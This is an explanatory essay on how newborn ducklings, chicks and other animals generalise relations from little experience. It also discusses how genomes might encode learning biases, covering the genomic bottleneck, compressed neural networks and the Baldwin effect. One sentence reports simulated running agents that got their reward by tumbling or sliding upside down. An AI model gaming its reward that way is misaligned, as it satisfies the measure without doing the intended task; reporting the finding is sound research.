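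The share of ducklings that matched is also easy to misread. The earlier example of 41 ducklings that follow the relation and 72 that choose at random is one case of a general formula. If a fraction f of the ducklings always follow the relation and the rest toss a coin, the share that match is

f + (1 − f)/2

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives f = 0.36, so about 36% of the ducklings follow the relation. The confidence interval for the matching share, 59% to 76%, gives a range of 18% to 52% for f. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real ducklings may not divide into perfect followers and ducklings that choose at random. If the followers chose the matching pair only 80% of the time, they would have to make up 60% of the ducklings. If some ducklings preferred the opposite relation, the share of followers would have to exceed theirs by 36 percentage points.

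Chicks vary in whether they prefer a familiar object to a new one. Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, kept 32 chicks with a single object on a screen for a day, then tracked their choices between it and a new object for five days. Seventeen clearly preferred the familiar object, 11 had no clear preference and 4 clearly preferred the new one. If the 11 undecided chicks had split evenly, about 70% of the chicks would have leaned towards the familiar object. The ducklings' 68% is therefore not obviously low for imprinting, even though they had to respond to a relation between new objects after much less exposure. The comparison is loose because the species and the scoring differ.

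The length of exposure might also have led some ducklings to choose the mismatched pair. According to McCabe's 2019 review, chicks that had spent 15 minutes with a coloured object would press a pedal to see a new colour instead. This preference was weaker after 30 minutes, and after an hour they chose the familiar colour. The ducklings were exposed for 25 minutes, at which point chicks still show some preference for novelty. If ducklings share this preference and it extends to relations, some that had learned the relation could have approached the mismatched pair because it was more novel.

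An animal can also follow a relation in a choice like this without being able to use it in other tasks. Gentner and colleagues describe infant chimpanzees that played with two identical toys and then spent longer with a new unlike pair than with a new like pair. After playing with two unlike toys, they spent longer with the like pair. Yet the same animals failed a test in which they saw one pair and had to choose another with the same relation. The ducklings' task had a similar format to that harder test, but it measured only which pair they preferred to follow. Their success shows that early experience influenced this preference, but not whether they could use "same" for anything else.

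### One pair, thousands of views

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, estimate how many images a newborn animal learns from, assuming that a visual system makes one small learning step every 100 milliseconds, or ten a second. At that rate, an animal that sleeps for half of its first day would take in about 430,000 images, and 25 minutes with one pair would give 15,000 views.

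The rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Pandey and colleagues take it from research on the neocortex, which birds do not have, although they note that bird brains have similar cells and circuits. They call their comparison rough. If a duckling learned once a second, it would get 1,500 views, or 750 if it looked at the objects only half the time. All these totals are far greater than one, so the broad point holds even if the rate is far off.

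The count of 15,000 views overstates how much new information the duckling received, because most of the views would be nearly identical. If the objects circled once every 40 seconds, as in the group's later studies, they would move less than one degree between learning steps and complete about 37 turns in 25 minutes. Each turn would supply about 400 views, and later turns would largely repeat them, except where the duckling had moved.

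Repetition can still help a young bird learn. McCabe explains in his 2026 review that a chick needs time to become familiar with an individual from different angles and in different light. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage. Those sessions amount to 120,000 views under Pandey and colleagues' assumption.

But extra views do not help a duckling decide which rule to generalise, as the example of the red spheres showed. The duckling had thousands of examples of what the objects look like, but only one from which to learn that their relation was the thing to follow. Counting views instead of pairs therefore multiplies the number of examples by thousands.

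The ducklings may also have seen other ducklings before they saw the pair. In the 2019 study, each duckling first spent an hour in a lit chamber with up to three others, because early light and company strengthen imprinting. Monteiro and colleagues included a similar step and cite the 2016 experiment as a precedent for their procedure, so the original birds may have had such an hour too. At ten steps a second, an hour provides 36,000 views, more than twice as many as the exposure itself. Ducklings also look alike, so the hour might have given all the birds practice at seeing likeness, though it could not by itself explain why some went on to prefer unlike pairs. If so, the pair the experimenters chose was not the only relevant thing the ducklings had seen.

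### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test whether ducklings learn a relation or respond only to the variety of colours, an experimenter could use cubes that are red on top and blue below. One test pair would have both cubes upright, and the other would have one upright and one upside down. Both pairs contain the same colours in the same amounts, and every cube is equally varied. A duckling that responds to variety should have no preference, while one that compares the cubes should follow the pair whose relation, same or different, matches that of its training pair. The training pairs would need the same kind of design in other colours, so that two-coloured objects were not new to the ducklings at test.

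Symmetry needs a different test, because two upright cubes are also more symmetrical than an upright and an inverted one. Shoe-shaped objects would work, because a left shoe beside a right shoe makes a symmetrical display of two different objects, while two left shoes are identical but do not mirror each other. After training on two identical objects, a duckling that prefers identical objects should choose the two left shoes, and one that prefers symmetry should choose the left and right pair. The experimenter would first have to check that ducklings can tell a left shoe from a right one.

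Displays of four objects could show whether ducklings learn a particular level of variety. An unlike pair has an entropy of 1 bit, as do four objects that form two matching pairs, while four different objects have 2 bits. A duckling that had imprinted on an unlike pair and was looking for the same level of variety should therefore follow the two matching pairs. One that had learned either "no two alike" or just a preference for more variety should follow the four different objects. Because this test can't separate those last two possibilities, it would have to accompany the one with upright and inverted cubes.

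To measure how strongly ducklings care about the relation, an experiment would have to set it against a familiar object. After training on two green spheres, a duckling could choose between two blue cubes, which keep the relation but are unfamiliar, and a green sphere with a blue cube, which breaks the relation but includes one of the original objects. Ducklings that follow the green sphere might still have learned the relation, but it would matter less to them than a familiar object. Automatic tracking, which the 2021 study used, would measure the strength of each bird's preference.

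Testing some birds only after a night's rest would show whether the preference lasts. In an experiment described in McCabe's 2026 review, chicks that could rest undisturbed from about five hours after training scored 85 on a later preference test, where 50 means no preference. Chicks whose rest the experimenters interrupted during those hours scored 56, even though they could rest afterwards. The 2016 ducklings were tested half an hour after exposure, too soon to show whether what they had learned would last until the next day.

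Testing whether one example is enough requires varying the number of pairs and the viewing time separately. Some ducklings would watch one pair for 25 minutes, some would watch five pairs with the same relation for five minutes each, and some would watch one pair for five minutes. None would meet other ducklings beforehand. Gentner and colleagues argue that people come to notice a relation by comparing several examples of it. If ducklings learn that way, those that see five pairs should match more often than those that see one pair for the same total time. If one pair works just as well, the ducklings were probably ready to generalise the relation before the exposure began.

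## What do other animals learn from little or no experience?

Experiments on newly hatched chicks show how specific an unlearned readiness can be. Three kinds of experiment are relevant to what animals can do with little experience, but they measure different things. Preference studies record what an animal prefers before any relevant experience. Exposure studies present something to a young animal for hours or days, without reward, and then test how it generalises. Training studies reward adults over thousands of trials until they respond to a relation. The duckling experiment is an exposure study, but writers often compare it with training studies.

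### Preferences at first sight

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, reduced a film of a walking hen to 13 moving points of light. Their chicks hatched in the dark, spent half an hour on a slow treadmill in darkness, and then had six minutes in a runway with a different display at each end. The chicks stayed longer near the walking hen than near the same points rotating as a rigid object or moving at random. But they had no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each point kept its own movement but was in the wrong place. They also had no preference between the hen and a walking cat, a potential predator.

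The experiment used 765 chicks, with 95 to 100 in each comparison, so the group preferences are reliable, but individual chicks varied a great deal. The reported test statistics imply that the display opposite the walking hen accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how long chicks stayed near her. Before any visual experience, chicks seem to have a weak preference for anything that moves as vertebrates do. In nature, the nearest walking animal is usually the mother. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that this preference directs the chick to the right class of object, and that the chick then learns the particular one through imprinting.

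Size and colour also affect which objects chicks approach. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, offered chicks one large square on one screen and five small squares with the same total area on another. When all the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first, and chicks spent 67% of their time near it. When all the squares were yellow, only 16 of 40 went to the large one first, which is not reliably different from chance, and another 22 chicks never approached either screen. When the large square was red and the small ones were yellow, chicks spent 85% of their time near the red one. When the colours were swapped, they spent about 72% of their time near the small red squares, so colour had a stronger effect than size. Hens are larger than chicks and have redder heads,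 so both preferences would help a chick find its mother among its siblings.

Experimenters can easily misidentify what a newborn animal prefers. In *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, Versace, Schill and colleagues (2016) expected chicks to prefer closed tubes to open ones, because living things are filled. Instead, 100 of 162 inexperienced chicks (62%) went first to the open tube, as did 27 of 31 when the tubes were too narrow to hide in. In further tests, 32 of 40 chicks chose a tube with a black cap over an open one, and 30 of 34 chose a black disc on white over a white disc on black. The chicks were therefore probably responding to a dark centre rather than to hollowness. Similarly, the ducklings in the imprinting experiment may have responded to variety or symmetry rather than to whether objects were the same.

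Researchers also cannot infer a chick's predispositions from what would be useful to it. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (2023) reports a failed prediction of this kind. Animals usually keep the same end forward as they move, but chicks did not prefer an object that did so, and females preferred one that did not.

Two other findings are closer to the duckling results because they concern how two things go together. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that inexperienced female chicks preferred two point-light hens facing each other to two hens back to back. Males had no preference. Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, tested whether chicks share the human tendency to match the nonsense word "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones. Forty chicks,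 each a day old, first spent half an hour with shapes that had both round and spiky edges. They then chose between a round shape and a spiky one while a speaker played one of the words. Of the chicks that heard "bouba", 80% went first to the round shape, compared with 25% of those that heard "kiki". So a bird can hatch with a bias about which things belong together, even things as unfamiliar as a recorded human word.

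Learning can start in the egg, so a newly hatched animal is not necessarily inexperienced. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes how duck embryos hear duck calls, including their own, and how this small amount of experience shapes which calls they approach after hatching. Darkness prevents visual experience but doesn't block sound, so the evidence for unlearned preferences is strongest for what chicks see.

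None of these preferences is for similarity itself. A preference for red, moving or dark-centred things gives a young bird something to learn about, but it does not determine which feature of that thing the bird will generalise to new ones.

### Patterns of like and unlike items

The closest parallel to the duckling experiment comes from Versace, Spierings and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous generalization of abstract multimodal patterns in young domestic chicks*. They raised 388 chicks with like or unlike pairs. Some chicks saw the pattern as two shapes on a screen, some heard it as two short sounds, and some got both. Each chick then stood in a running wheel between a new like pair and a new unlike pair, and the wheel recorded how far the chick ran towards each. The table gives the average share of the distance that chicks ran towards the like pair.

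| How chicks met the pattern | Females raised with like pairs | Females raised with unlike pairs | Males raised with like pairs | Males raised with unlike pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and sound | 64% | 38% | 36% | 48% |
| Sight only | 59% | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Sound only | 52% | 49% | 51% | 58% |

Upbringing made a reliable difference only when sight and sound carried the same pattern. In that condition, females ran towards the familiar relation, and males raised with matching pairs ran towards the unfamiliar one. With sight alone, the condition most like the ducklings', the difference among females fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and there was almost no difference among males.

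Both sexes had evidently learned something, because a chick cannot avoid a familiar pattern without recognising it. But their opposite preferences largely cancel out when all the chicks are averaged together, and the effect of upbringing is then not significant (p = 0.12). If male ducklings share this preference for novelty, the 68% figure from 2016 would underestimate how many ducklings learned the relation.

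The comparison also makes the duckling result more surprising. These chicks had about 38 hours of exposure, about 90 times as much as the ducklings, and saw or heard two example pairs instead of one. Ducklings may learn relations more quickly than chicks, or newborn birds may learn more from solid objects circling an arena than from shapes on a screen. The 2016 experiment may also have overestimated the effect.

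Newly hatched chicks can learn to distinguish patterns that differ in neither variety nor symmetry. Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization of visual regularities in newly hatched chicks*, trained chicks to tell apart rows of three shapes, such as AAB and ABA, where each letter stands for a shape. A second experiment contrasted AAB with ABB and AAB with BAA. The chicks generalised what they had learned to new shapes. Every row contains two shapes of one kind and one of another, so all the rows have the same entropy, 0.92 bits, and a bird that measured only variety could not tell them apart. Symmetry might help in the first experiment, because ABA is symmetrical, but none of the rows in the second experiment is. To distinguish those, a chick has to register where in the row the two matching shapes are. However, these chicks learned through training, so the result shows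 what they can detect, not what they would generalise unprompted from one example.

Chicks also learn arrangements by exposure alone. Rosa-Salva, Fiser and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous Learning of Visual Structures in Domestic Chicks*, kept 64 female chicks for six days with three red shapes in a fixed order, then gave them a choice between that row and the same shapes in a different order. Of the distance the chicks ran, 58% was towards the familiar row (p = 0.028), which is a small effect after so much exposure. In a later test with only two of the shapes, they preferred the pair that had stood at the two ends of the row to a pair that had stood side by side. They seem to have remembered which shapes were at the ends better than which were next to each other. A learner could have stored either from the same row, so this preference is an inductive bias.

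The experimenters used only females because males had shown no consistent preference in a pilot. *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* (2020) found that breed matters too, so a result from one group of chicks may not hold for all chicks, let alone ducklings.

### Lopsided generalisation between colours

An experiment on colour gives the clearest demonstration that a predisposition can shape generalisation as well as first approaches. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024) raised chicks for a day with a moving circle that was red, orange, yellow, green, turquoise or blue, with 48 to 59 chicks per colour. The next day, the chicks chose repeatedly between the familiar colour and others in the same range, either red to yellow or blue to green.

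For comparison, the researchers worked out what an unbiased learner would do, using a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard. It says that the chance of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls steadily with the perceived distance between them. A chick that followed this law would never prefer a new colour to the familiar one, and its preference for the familiar colour would grow as the alternative became less similar. Because distance is the same in both directions, a chick raised with red should reject yellow as firmly as a chick raised with yellow rejects red. A chick raised with orange should prefer orange, and its interest should fall equally towards red and yellow.

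The real chicks' behaviour contradicted each of these predictions. Chicks raised with red mostly preferred it more strongly the closer the alternative was to yellow, but they preferred a slightly less extreme red to the familiar one. Those raised with yellow or orange had almost flat responses. Those raised with turquoise preferred it to greens, but preferred one of the blues to turquoise. Inattention cannot explain these differences, because all six groups spent a similar share of time near the familiar colour when it was shown alone (68% to 73%).

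Other chicks, tested within hours of first seeing light, spent 65% of their time with red rather than yellow, and 55% with blue rather than green. They showed no preference between red and orange. The colours that supported clear generalisation were the ones that chicks already preferred.

Wang and colleagues built a model from these starting preferences. Each colour i has a value vᵢ, and a chick choosing between colours i and j picks i with probability

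vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

At each step of exposure, the value of every colour changes according to

vᵢ → vᵢ × (1 + α wᵢ)

The learning rate α is 0.01. The weight wᵢ is largest for the colour shown and falls quickly for colours further away. Red and orange start at the same value, about twice that of yellow.

Suppose red starts at 1 and yellow at 0.5, and the two are far enough apart that exposure to one doesn't change the other. An inexperienced chick then chooses red 67% of the time. A chick raised with yellow needs 70 steps to bring yellow level with red. After 100 steps, which represent one day in the model, it chooses yellow over red 57% of the time, while a chick raised with red chooses red over yellow 84% of the time. After 300 steps, or five days, the figures are 91% and 98%. The starting bias therefore has a large effect at first, but the effect shrinks with experience.

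The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting preferences in place of the prior. But the values measure attraction, not the probabilities of stated hypotheses, so "Bayesian" describes the form of the calculation more than what happens in a chick's brain.

The model explained 98% of the variation between test colours after one day with red, and 81% after five days. For yellow it explained 74% after five days but only 39% after one, when there was little variation to explain. The model's starting values came from different birds, which counts in its favour. But in the model, five days count as only three times as much learning as one day, and the researchers tested it only on the range from red to yellow.

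The researchers also use Bayes' rule to suggest why chicks favour red, although hens are mostly brown. A colour is a good sign of a hen if it is common on hens and rare elsewhere. In an example with invented numbers, red covers 10% of a hen's surface and 1% of the background, while brown covers 60% of the hen and 40% of the background. Seeing red then favours "hen" by 10 to 1, and seeing brown by only 1.5 to 1. The argument works less well for blue, which is rare in the landscape, because the wild hens they describe are yellowish-brown and red.

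If the ducklings had hatched with a bias towards either "same" or "different", a short exposure should have taught them one relation better than the other, as it did with red and yellow in the colour study. The Oxford group reported that the ducklings learned both relations equally well, which counts against a strong bias either way. Any bias they had was probably towards noticing the relation at all.

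### Repetition and sameness in human infants

The human evidence is less controlled, because researchers can't raise babies in the dark. Versace and Vallortigara report that human newborns, like chicks, prefer to look at face-like patterns and biological motion. Gervain and colleagues (2008), in *The Neonate Brain Detects Speech Structure*, used near-infrared light to measure brain activity in babies a few days old while they heard three-syllable strings. Strings that ended in a repetition, such as "mubaba", produced a stronger response than strings of three different syllables. This difference disappeared when another syllable separated the two matching ones. The newborn brain thus seems to be sensitive specifically to immediate repetition.

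In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus and colleagues (1999) played infants two minutes of three-syllable strings with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", then strings made of new syllables. The infants attended longer to strings that broke the pattern. Later attempts gave mixed results, especially with sounds other than speech. In *The Profile of Abstract Rule Learning in Infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019) combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and concluded that infants are most likely to learn such patterns from material that is meaningful to them. As with the chicks' colours, how well a pattern generalises depends on the stimuli in which it appears.

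Infants may also find one relation easier than the other. Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018) found that when infants had to learn two rules at the same time, they learned the one based on "same" but not the one based on "different". The ducklings had an easier problem, because each bird saw only one of the two relations.

A seven-month-old has heard months of speech, and even a newborn has heard some in the womb. The infant studies show that people generalise patterns quickly from an early age, but not whether infants would do so without hearing speech first.

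### Relations learned for a reward

In the best-known training experiments, an animal sees two pictures and earns food by making one response if they are the same and another if they differ. Wright and Kelly summarise a series in which researchers trained rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons on pairs drawn from eight pictures. All of them took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn these pairs. The researchers then tested the animals with new pictures, doubled the training set, and repeated this until the animals did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones, responding correctly 80% to 85% of the time. They later gave the same task to two members of the crow family, Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies.

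| Species | Correct on new pictures after training with eight | Training pictures needed for full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Better than monkeys and pigeons | 128 |

The monkeys and pigeons learned the task with the first eight pictures, but nothing they learned carried over to new pictures. Eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, few enough to memorise, and an animal that memorises the pairs gets the same rewards as one that compares the pictures. The animals needed fewer trials to learn each later set, and they generalised better as the pictures became more varied.

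Wright and Kelly had expected nutcrackers to do well because they hide thousands of seeds and must remember where each one is. Magpies depend much less on stored food but did equally well, so the researchers attribute the result to brain structures that the two species share rather than to seed-hiding itself.

Insects can also learn the relation of sameness. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) describes an experiment by Giurfa and colleagues (2001) in which honeybees encountered a sample stimulus at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and had to choose the arm marked with the same stimulus. The bees transferred the rule to new stimuli, and from one sense to another. The review leaves open whether this requires a concept of sameness or only simpler associations. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, argues that low-level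 strategies cannot explain the results.

Bumblebees have been given a version of a test that has not yet been run on ducklings, in which a relation competes with a familiar object. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) reports that wild bees tended to follow the relation when their choices were not rewarded. These were foraging adults with plenty of visual experience, so the finding does not show that the preference is unlearned.

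### Why trials and minutes do not share a scale

Wright and Kelly write that trained animals took "many orders of magnitude longer" than the ducklings' "near-instantaneous" learning. The size of this gap depends on whether it is measured in trials or time. If a trial takes ten seconds, 3,000 trials last a little over eight hours. That is 20 times the ducklings' 25 minutes, but less than a quarter of the 38 hours that chicks spent with their patterns in the 2017 study.

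A larger problem is that the trained animal has more to learn. It must learn that its responses bring food, that both pictures matter, that their relation matters more than what they show, and which response goes with which relation. A duckling follows things without training, and the experiment doesn't require it to connect a relation with an arbitrary response.

Capuchin monkeys can need thousands of trials to learn a harder task. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) showed five monkeys a pair of icons and rewarded them for choosing another pair with the same relation. All five already knew how to use the touchscreen and match single pictures. Three of them needed 4,839, 9,908 and 20,170 trials to master the first four pairs, and the other two had not mastered them when training stopped after more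 than 14,000 trials each. The three successful monkeys then needed on average 65% fewer trials for a second set. The icons in that set were new, so the monkeys must have learned something about the task in general. But none of the three matched the new pairs to the required standard straight away, which an animal that had fully grasped the relation should be able to do.

The scores also measure different things. The nutcrackers' 66% is a share of choices, while the ducklings' 68% is a share of birds. A duckling can count as a success with a slight preference, but a monkey has to be right at least four times in five to count as one.

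Comparisons between species are safer when the species are tested with the same method. Nutcrackers and pigeons saw the same pictures under the same rules, so the difference in what they carried over from the first eight pictures to new ones is good evidence that the two species generalise differently. No such comparison yet includes ducks.

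## How could evolution put such a bias into a brain?

A newly hatched duckling has little time to learn whom to follow. McCabe notes that isolation can be very dangerous for a young animal, and a duckling that follows the wrong thing is as isolated as one that follows nothing. Its mother also looks different as she turns, walks away and moves between sun and shade. A duckling that stored one exact picture of her might not recognise her once she turned. Some relations between her parts survive these changes. For example, her bill differs in colour from her feathers in any light, and her left side matches her right. A duckling that stored such relations would recognise her more often, so selection could favour a readiness to learn them. This argument fits the 2016 experiment best if the ducklings treated the two moving objects as parts of a single mother.

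Selection could not simply build in a picture of the mother, because adults differ from one another. McCabe adds that a preference for one particular individual could do harm if that bird were absent. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes a similar division of labour between genes and learning, in which a fruit-eating animal, for example, might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

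Being competent from the start has a large advantage. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, express this as a formula for the probability p that an animal is still alive at each step:

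p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − k(1 − c(t))]

Here c is the share of an animal's decisions that are correct, and k measures how dangerous a mistake is. With k = 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. The second animal can improve its chances by learning, but only if it survives long enough to learn.

Selection might have favoured a bias towards relations for these reasons, but they are not evidence that it did. Nobody appears to have measured whether ducklings that match relations more strongly survive better, or whether they pass the trait on. Breeding from the ducklings that match most strongly would show whether the trait is heritable. Some variation to select from seems likely, since chick breeds differ in how they learn visual patterns. The bias could also be a by-product of the ability to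 follow moving objects. To do this, an animal must judge whether what it sees now is like what it saw a moment ago, and the same machinery might then compare two objects side by side.

### Why genes cannot list the connections

If a bias is inherited, the genome has to influence how the brain is wired. Zador shows that the genome cannot list all the connections in a large brain. DNA is made of four kinds of nucleotide, so each nucleotide can carry at most 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides and can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.

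Zador assumes the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), for a total of 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing them all takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He gives no figures for a bird, so the chicken row below uses round numbers of 10⁹ nucleotides and 2 × 10⁸ neurons, again with 1,000 synapses each. The worm is *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

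| Animal | Most the genome can hold (bits) | Connections | Bits needed to list them | Genome compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | About 600,000 times too small |
| Chicken | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10¹² | About 2,800 times too small |
| Worm | 2 × 10⁸ | 7,000 | 6 × 10⁴ | About 3,500 times larger than needed |

The worm's genome has ample room for a complete list of its neural connections, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. The chicken's genome doesn't have room for such a list, although the gap is much smaller than in humans. Even if the chicken had a tenth as many neurons, its list would be over 200 times too long. These comparisons overstate the genome's capacity, because they assume that all of it is available for describing the brain.

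Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead carry rules from which the wiring develops. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) says that brain development is not merely a "look-up table". A rule can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules connect neurons whose surface molecules match, or repeat one small circuit many times.

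Rules also tend to cover cases that a list would miss. In the earlier toy world of four colours and four shapes, a brain could store "same" as a table of 256 answers, one for each ordered pair, but the table would have no answer for a pair that included a fifth colour. A circuit that compares two objects feature by feature works for new objects, and it takes less information to describe than the table once there are many kinds of object. If the genome has room for the circuit but not for the table, the limit favours the general solution. In machine learning, a constraint with this effect is called a regulariser. It stops a learner from fitting accidental details of its examples.

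The genomic bottleneck can explain why an inherited bias is general, but not why it concerns relations, because "follow red things" is a short rule too. Any preference for simplicity leaves the same gap. The limit on genome size also isn't fixed. Zador notes that one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger than the human genome. He takes this as a hint that the small size of our genome may be useful, but genomes can also vary in size for reasons unrelated to brains.

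### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea with two artificial networks. The larger one represents the brain and performs a task. The smaller one represents the genome and is used only to produce the larger network's weights.

Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real neurons. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. Repeating this for every pair sets all the weights in the large network. The small network has far fewer adjustable numbers than the large network has weights, so it cannot store each weight separately and has to rely on regularities among them.

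The researchers trained the two networks alternately. In the first task, the large network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 images at a time. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they tested the large network with weights taken straight from the small one. They did the same with a nine-layer convolutional network that sorted colour photographs into ten categories. Guessing would be right 10% of the time in both tasks.

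| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the 322-fold case, 1,973 numbers generated the network's 636,010 parameters, and the network kept most of its ability. A description much smaller than a network can therefore give it a complex skill before it has any experience of its own. This is less than the 2,800-fold compression that the chicken figures require, but the researchers point out that the smallest workable description grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a larger brain could be more compressible.

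The evidence that compression favours general solutions is mixed. A network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly from weights compressed on digits than from random weights. The photograph network did better on pictures of house numbers. Its compressed weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, as the uncompressed weights did, but with 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one after 4.8. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than from scratch. So compression seems to preserve the general, simple visual features that early layers detect, but it does not make everything general.

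The clearest sign of regularisation came from a simulated running animal. Networks that started from random weights often learned to get their reward by tumbling or sliding upside down. Networks whose weights were generated by a small network ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

In the photograph task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. They had inherited an ability, with no sign of an improved way of learning. This result surprised the researchers and is the most important one for the duckling question. The procedure also differs from biological evolution because it passes on what each generation has learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and genes do not normally work this way. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic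 but think the net effect resembles ordinary evolution.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can affect inheritance even if parents pass on nothing they have learned. James Mark Baldwin and others proposed this in 1896, and it is now known as the Baldwin effect. Individuals that more readily learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, so genes that make that behaviour easier to learn become more common.

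*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simple simulation to show how strong the effect can be. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by its own gene. A gene has three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism sets for itself. Only one complete pattern of connections is useful, so the correct form of every gene can be called 1. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

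Without switches, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible organisms, and only one works. A population of 1,000 random organisms would contain it about once in 1,000 generations. Even then, mating would usually break up the successful combination, because the partner's genes would be wrong in several places. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

With learning, each organism has 1,000 trials in its life. It sets all its switches at random on each trial and keeps the right pattern if it finds it. In the starting mixture given in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), each gene has a probability of 0.5 of being ? (a switch), 0.25 of being 1 and 0.25 of being 0. An organism can succeed only if it has no 0, which has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The first generation should therefore contain about three such organisms. They have 13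 switches on average, but some have far fewer. Averaged over the possible numbers of switches, each has about an 18% chance of finding the pattern, so one organism should succeed roughly every two generations.

If a thousand organisms each make a thousand learning trials, together they make a million attempts at about a million combinations. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that, in a hard search like this one, a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as producing a new organism.

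Learning helps in finding the target and also gives partial success some value. The table shows how an organism's chance of success depends on its number of switches if all its other genes are correct.

| Switches left to learning | Combinations to try | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% |

Each switch replaced by a correct gene halves the search. Organisms that find the pattern earlier are more likely to become parents, so selection now favors each additional correct gene. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. According to Houghton, the 0 form disappears within about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of the genes as 1 and 45% as ?. An average organism then has about 9 switches, compared with about 13 in the first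 organisms able to succeed. Organisms don't inherit learned settings, but their genes come to specify some of what those first organisms had to learn.

The remaining connections can stay unspecified for a long time. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few, because they can be learned in a few trials. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) followed a very large number of runs of the model until each population was genetically uniform, and found that selection on individuals does not optimise the amount of learning in the model.

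A bias towards relations could have evolved in a similar way. Every generation of ducklings has to recognise a mother from changing views, so genes could gradually come to encode the parts of the solution that never change. Her appearance changes every generation, so ducklings would still have to learn it. *How to Shift Bias* likens a strong bias in machine learning to instinct and a weak one to learning, and argues that the Baldwin effect moves a population from weak bias towards strong.

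Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their simulation is deliberately extreme. If useful traits can evolve through small improvements, as many biologists believe, evolution doesn't need learning to guide it. The ability to compare two objects might well have evolved this way, since even a rough comparison is more useful than none. The simulated organisms must also recognise when they have found the right pattern, but a duckling gets no such signal because imprinting is unrewarded. The closing of its sensitive period does resemble the freezing of the switches in the simulation.

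### Evolved starting weights

Zador describes learning and evolution as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an individual learns during its life. In the outer loop, evolution changes what the next generation starts with, and the number of offspring takes the place of a reward. The outer loop is slow, but Zador points out that it has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Meta-learning has the same structure.

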